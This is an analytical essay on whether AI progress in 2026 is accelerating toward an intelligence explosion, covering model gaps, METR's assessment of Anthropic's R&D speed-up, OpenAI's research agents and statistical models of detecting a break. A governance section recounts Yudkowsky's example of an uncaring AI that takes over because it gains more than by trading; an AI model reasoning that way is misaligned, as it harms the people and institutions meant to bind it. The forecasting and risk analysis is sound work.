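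None of these figures suggests that the leaders are steadily pulling away. The British government's AI Security Institute found the gap in cyber capabilities was six to ten months for most of 2025 and had narrowed to four to seven by this summer, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, but that is a small change for such a rough measure.

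According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated that closed models were about 4.4 months ahead of open-weight ones on METR's time horizons. It also estimated that closed models doubled their time horizon every 5.5 months, so by the formula above they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If they started doubling it every month, the same lead would let them handle tasks 21 times as long.

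Open models were improving faster, with a doubling every 3.9 months. At those rates they would overtake the closed ones around the middle of 2027. That seems unlikely, because followers can copy what the leader has worked out, and they would lose this advantage as they caught up. Access to a model's weights also doesn't guarantee the means to run it. Mozilla's setup for one of the best open models, Kimi K3, calls for at least 64 AI chips. Only a few of the many people who can own a copy of a strong model can therefore use it on a large scale.

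The gap between the companies' unreleased models is harder to judge because release dates set no firm limit on it. If two companies published AI-written proofs of the same famous theorem on the same day, the second would either have had its proof already or have produced one within hours. Either would suggest that the two were close in that kind of mathematics, but the first company could have found its proof months earlier and waited to publish.

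Public comparisons miss any lead that companies keep to themselves. For this reason, Epoch AI inferred that the true lag of open models may exceed four months, according to Tech Jack Solutions. If a leading company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that seems four months behind is really seven months behind. A hidden lead could compound, because the company's own researchers use the model first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. OpenAI argues that governments should require AI labs to report publicly on how far AI is speeding up their research. Such reports could reveal a growing lead before a released model did.

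The close competition between AI systems supports Hanson's view of how AI knowledge spreads. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast, because he expected one system to pull ahead only once it could do AI research itself, and his scenario allows for many close competitors until then.

### Ending competition by agreement

Competition could also end without any system racing ahead. Yudkowsky described this as his fallback in 2008. If digital minds couldn't improve quickly enough to take over, he hoped they would set up a constitutional order controlled by majority vote. He disliked the alternative, rivals with no authority above them, even more than Hanson disliked a singleton. He thought the rivals would waste enormous resources on defence and on racing to claim the universe, and nobody could stop the cruellest of them from creating minds to torture.

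Output could rise as smoothly as before under a political singleton of this kind, even as laws and courts replaced competition in determining which systems spread. Less ambitious agreements would only partly change selection. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents, for instance, would remove one way for AI to spread but leave companies free to compete in other ways.

Governments might instead take control to win the race. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the 2008 debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would leave such a technology to a private company. A state in the lead could use it to disarm other countries. Hanson warned that expecting this could help bring it about, because if each side believes the other will use any lead to dominate, they will race rather than share their work.

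To make losing more bearable, Hanson suggested that AI developers own shares in one another and exchange some of their information, so that everyone would gain from one company's success. He also wanted them to carry insurance against the harm their systems might do. These arrangements could keep competition going and make it less dangerous, but they depend on courts that can enforce contracts against the winner. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with an AI that doesn't care about people and can gain 10 units of whatever it values by trading or 1,000 by taking over. It would take over unless something had already bound it not to.

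An international agreement would face the same difficulty with its own members. If one member secretly broke a limit for six months while capability was doubling every six months, it would gain a factor of 2 over the others. With monthly doublings, it would gain a factor of 64. Inspectors would have much more time to catch a cheat if the agreement took effect before progress sped up.

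## Do the figures of 2026 show a break, and could we tell?

The parties to an agreement that has to take effect before AI progress speeds up need a way to tell whether progress has already sped up. By December 2026 there was good evidence that it had, at least at one leading company and on tasks with clear answers, but it was harder to tell what kind of speed-up this was. The pace may have risen once and then held, which would mean faster exponential growth. Or each gain may be speeding up the next, so that the pace keeps rising, which would be the kind of break an intelligence explosion requires.

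### One history on three scales

As with chess ratings, the shape of AI's growth curve depends partly on the units. If an AI system completes 90% of its tasks and improves by two percentage points a year, and the price customers pay doubles with every two-point gain, its growth is linear when measured by completion rate but exponential when measured by price.

| Year | Success rate | Average tasks per failure | Price |
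|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 | 8 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 | 16 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite | 32 |

The success rate rises in a straight line, the price grows exponentially, and the number of tasks per failure follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 5. The system stops making mistakes on tasks of that kind that year, but nothing dramatic happens.

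Ord uses the same contrast between reliability and time between failures. He compares the infinite time between failures at perfect reliability to an infinity in the first mathematical description of a black hole. That infinity, at the black hole's edge, turned out decades later to come from the choice of coordinates. He thinks METR's time horizons have a similar weakness. A model that was perfectly reliable on every kind of task in METR's collection would have an infinite time horizon, but might still be bad at creative work or learning from a few examples, which the tasks don't test.

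If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm, so the choice between the two matters less for a mathematical singularity. But a claim that AI is improving "faster than exponentially" can be true of a measure and false of its logarithm, so it means little until somebody names the measure.

### The speed-up of 2024

METR finds a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's chance of success on tasks of different lengths. Besides the usual 50% horizon, it publishes an 80% horizon, which is always much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% horizon as the better guide to how much work people can hand over without checking it.

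The latest version, Time Horizon 1.1, came out in January 2026 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Tadepalli used a doubling time of 131 days, which falls between the two at about sevenfold a year. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods.

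The essay predicted that the pace would fall again in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been moving a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning. A share that rises from 1% to 50% of the budget cannot grow fiftyfold again.

Other measures changed pace at about the same time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by about 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

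The index works somewhat like a chess rating, so when points rise steadily, the odds of solving a given problem grow exponentially. The most natural reading is that a new technique moved AI progress from one exponential to a faster one, much as a new technology takes over from an old one in a series of S-curves. Such a shift doesn't require AI to do its own research.

METR's horizon estimates may soon stop being useful for detecting further changes. The longest tasks in its current test take people 16 hours, and METR says the test can't estimate longer horizons. If horizons grow tenfold a year, they would go from two hours to that limit in about 11 months.

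### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of a more recent speed-up. The team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (statistical uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

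The answer also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. For similar reasons, Epoch AI prepares such data in four ways when it tests for acceleration, for example by counting only record-setting models or only major releases. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR also warned that growth in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

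Some of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three whose training ended between July and October. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump followed by a smaller change of slope. The jump came with Mythos, which replaced Opus as Anthropic's largest family of models, and progress after it was 1.63 times as fast as before. A larger model can raise scores once without speeding up later progress, so on this reading less of the improvement comes from a lasting acceleration, though a jump alone still doesn't explain the data.

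METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, which on its own would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Readers can't properly check this judgement because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence.

The closer a measure is to research results, the smaller the gain it shows from AI. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this figure that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though he assumes the new code is as good as the old, and some of his METR colleagues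 disagree with him. Progress on the index roughly doubled. The figures cover different periods, but weak links in research would also produce smaller gains closer to results, since writing code faster doesn't make the experiments finish sooner.

Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude worked under human supervision. A straight line through those two points reaches 50% in early 2027, while an S-curve through them would have reached 50% in October 2026. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Two points are too few to determine which of these curves is right.

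### What OpenAI's agents finish

In October, OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

Part of the rise may come from a change in the tasks, since OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have given the agents different work as the models improved. The effect could be large, because agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If those were the only two kinds of job and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the total, the average success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's real mixture is more complicated,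 and nobody outside the company knows how it changed.

OpenAI's results show less acceleration than Anthropic's. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's version, and the two versions may not be strictly comparable.

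The report also gives some evidence on whether the process of invention is changing. Researchers said people still supplied most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's two latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety and the later stages of training said people had supplied all of them. But some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with the coding agent Codex, and one said it had suggested important ones. Staff also thought they were still better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one doubted this would last. AI is therefore speeding up the testing of ideas more than it is replacing the people who propose and choose them.

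### A solved test and unfinished work

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test whose environments people can solve, rose quickly in 2026. When ARC Prize launched the test in March, leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

Steady exponential growth can produce a rise like this, even though it looks like a break. Suppose a score is a success rate that starts at 1%. If the odds of success double every month, the score reaches about 14% after four months and 72% after eight, so most of the visible change comes in the second half. The test was also new in March, so there is no earlier trend to show how many years of progress the jump represents.

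That same month, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. When staff graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

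Software has the same gap between passing a test and doing the job. In March, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes written by recent AI agents, even though those fixes had passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark.

These results make it doubtful that a model that passes every test could run a research programme. But they don't show that progress is slow, because a model could improve from 30% to 80% of Epoch AI's standard without meeting it on any task, then start passing many tasks within a few months.

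### An explosion with random timing

The equations for self-improvement give an exact date for an explosion, but real discoveries come at irregular intervals. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds chance to the model that Chan and colleagues used. It keeps that model's central values, under which capability initially doubles every 4.5 months and the growth rate is proportional to capability raised to the power of 0.39.

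In their version, each improvement multiplies capability by 1 + h, and the wait for the next one is random. If w₀ is the average wait at the start, the average wait after n improvements is

w₀ / (1 + h)^(0.39n)

If each improvement is 10%, h is 0.1. The first wait averages 19 days, and each average wait is 3.6% shorter than the one before. The infinitely many waits add up to 17 months on average, but the date could be earlier or later by chance.

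| Size of each improvement | Average date of the explosion | Range that contains 90% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

When progress consists of many small improvements, the short and long waits between them mostly cancel out. When it depends on a few large ones, a single slow discovery can delay progress by months. In this model, chance affects only the timing of an explosion, and whether one happens still depends on whether r exceeds 1.

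Not knowing r creates more uncertainty about long delays than luck does. Li and colleagues drew r from an illustrative range based on one published estimate. When r was above 1, the median wait was about 17 months, but 15% of cases took more than five years and 7% took more than ten.

Waiting for a clearer date doesn't help much either, because the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the expected time left before the explosion. If each improvement doubles capability, the expected time left is always about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The model begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late for a 95% chance.

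As in Ord's theorem on generation time, growth does not become infinite in a finite time if each improvement can help with the next only after a fixed delay, but it can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and the same central values, the cumulative number of doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

### How long before anyone could tell?

Li and colleagues then asked how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish an explosion from steady exponential growth. Under steady growth, improvements keep arriving at the same average rate. In an explosion, the rate rises with each one. The observer knows the starting rate, knows how much the rate would rise, sees every improvement and makes one decision. For small improvements, the number needed is approximately

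n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here ℓ = 0.39 × ln(1 + h) is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement. The value of z depends on how often the observer may be wrong. It is 1.645 if the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing an explosion are each limited to 5%.

For 10% improvements, ℓ is about 0.0372 and the formula's two factors are 3.19 and 8.98, so the observer needs about 29 improvements. The formula is approximate, and the exact minimum is 30. The explosion takes an expected 17 months, and the thirtieth improvement arrives after 11.4 months on average. By then, improvements are arriving three times as often as at the start.

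| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time by then | Average time left | Arrival rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 3 times |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 11 times |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 89 times |

The early improvements provide almost no evidence because the two rates still barely differ. The evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements, so most of it comes from the later ones. Smaller improvements give earlier warning because the observer sees many more of them in the same time.

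Real observers know much less. Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that observers who don't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. For 10% improvements, that would be about 45, reached nearly 14 months into the expected 17. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of improvements would be enough. Outsiders also mostly see finished models, each combining many improvements.

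Li and colleagues present these months as illustrations of the model, not as forecasts. The model leaves out shortages of compute and data, and nobody has measured how large a typical "improvement" in AI research is. In the model, an explosion also accelerates from the first improvement the observer sees, while a real one might begin partway through the record.

### A break or a faster exponential?

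The figures from 2026 fit the two kinds of speed-up to different degrees.

| Figures | Pace rose once, then held | Pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index since September 2024 | Fits | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's index since August 2025 | Fits | Weak support at most |
| METR's time horizons | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | Fits | Fits |
| OpenAI's task success, research led by Claude, ARC-AGI-3 | Fits | Fits |

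Anthropic's results come closest to showing a rising pace. AI's share of the speed-up seems to be growing, and METR saw no bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident. But the figure of 1.9 compares the slopes of two straight lines, and a single shift to a faster exponential would be enough to produce that change in slope.

Growth can also accelerate without any feedback, as in Christiano's example of a fast-growing sector inside a slower economy. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026 up to the time of writing. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and combined revenue can accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate. Suppose one company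 has a tenth of all revenue and grows tenfold a year, while the other grows 3.5-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A record of the best AI scores can steepen in the same way when a company that improves faster takes the lead.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The policy sets this at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather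 than on what it had observed in current models.

The next year should separate the two possibilities better than the past year has. On METR's graph, as dprkay reads it, Anthropic's index is now rising by about 29 points a year. In the next six months, the index will gain 14.5 points if that pace holds and about 17 if the pace is doubling every year. A difference of less than 3 points would be easy to miss, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, was almost 7 points wide on its own version of the index. After a full year, the gains would be 29 and 42 points, a difference much harder to miss.

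Outsiders would probably find out about a break later than the company involved. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it covers.
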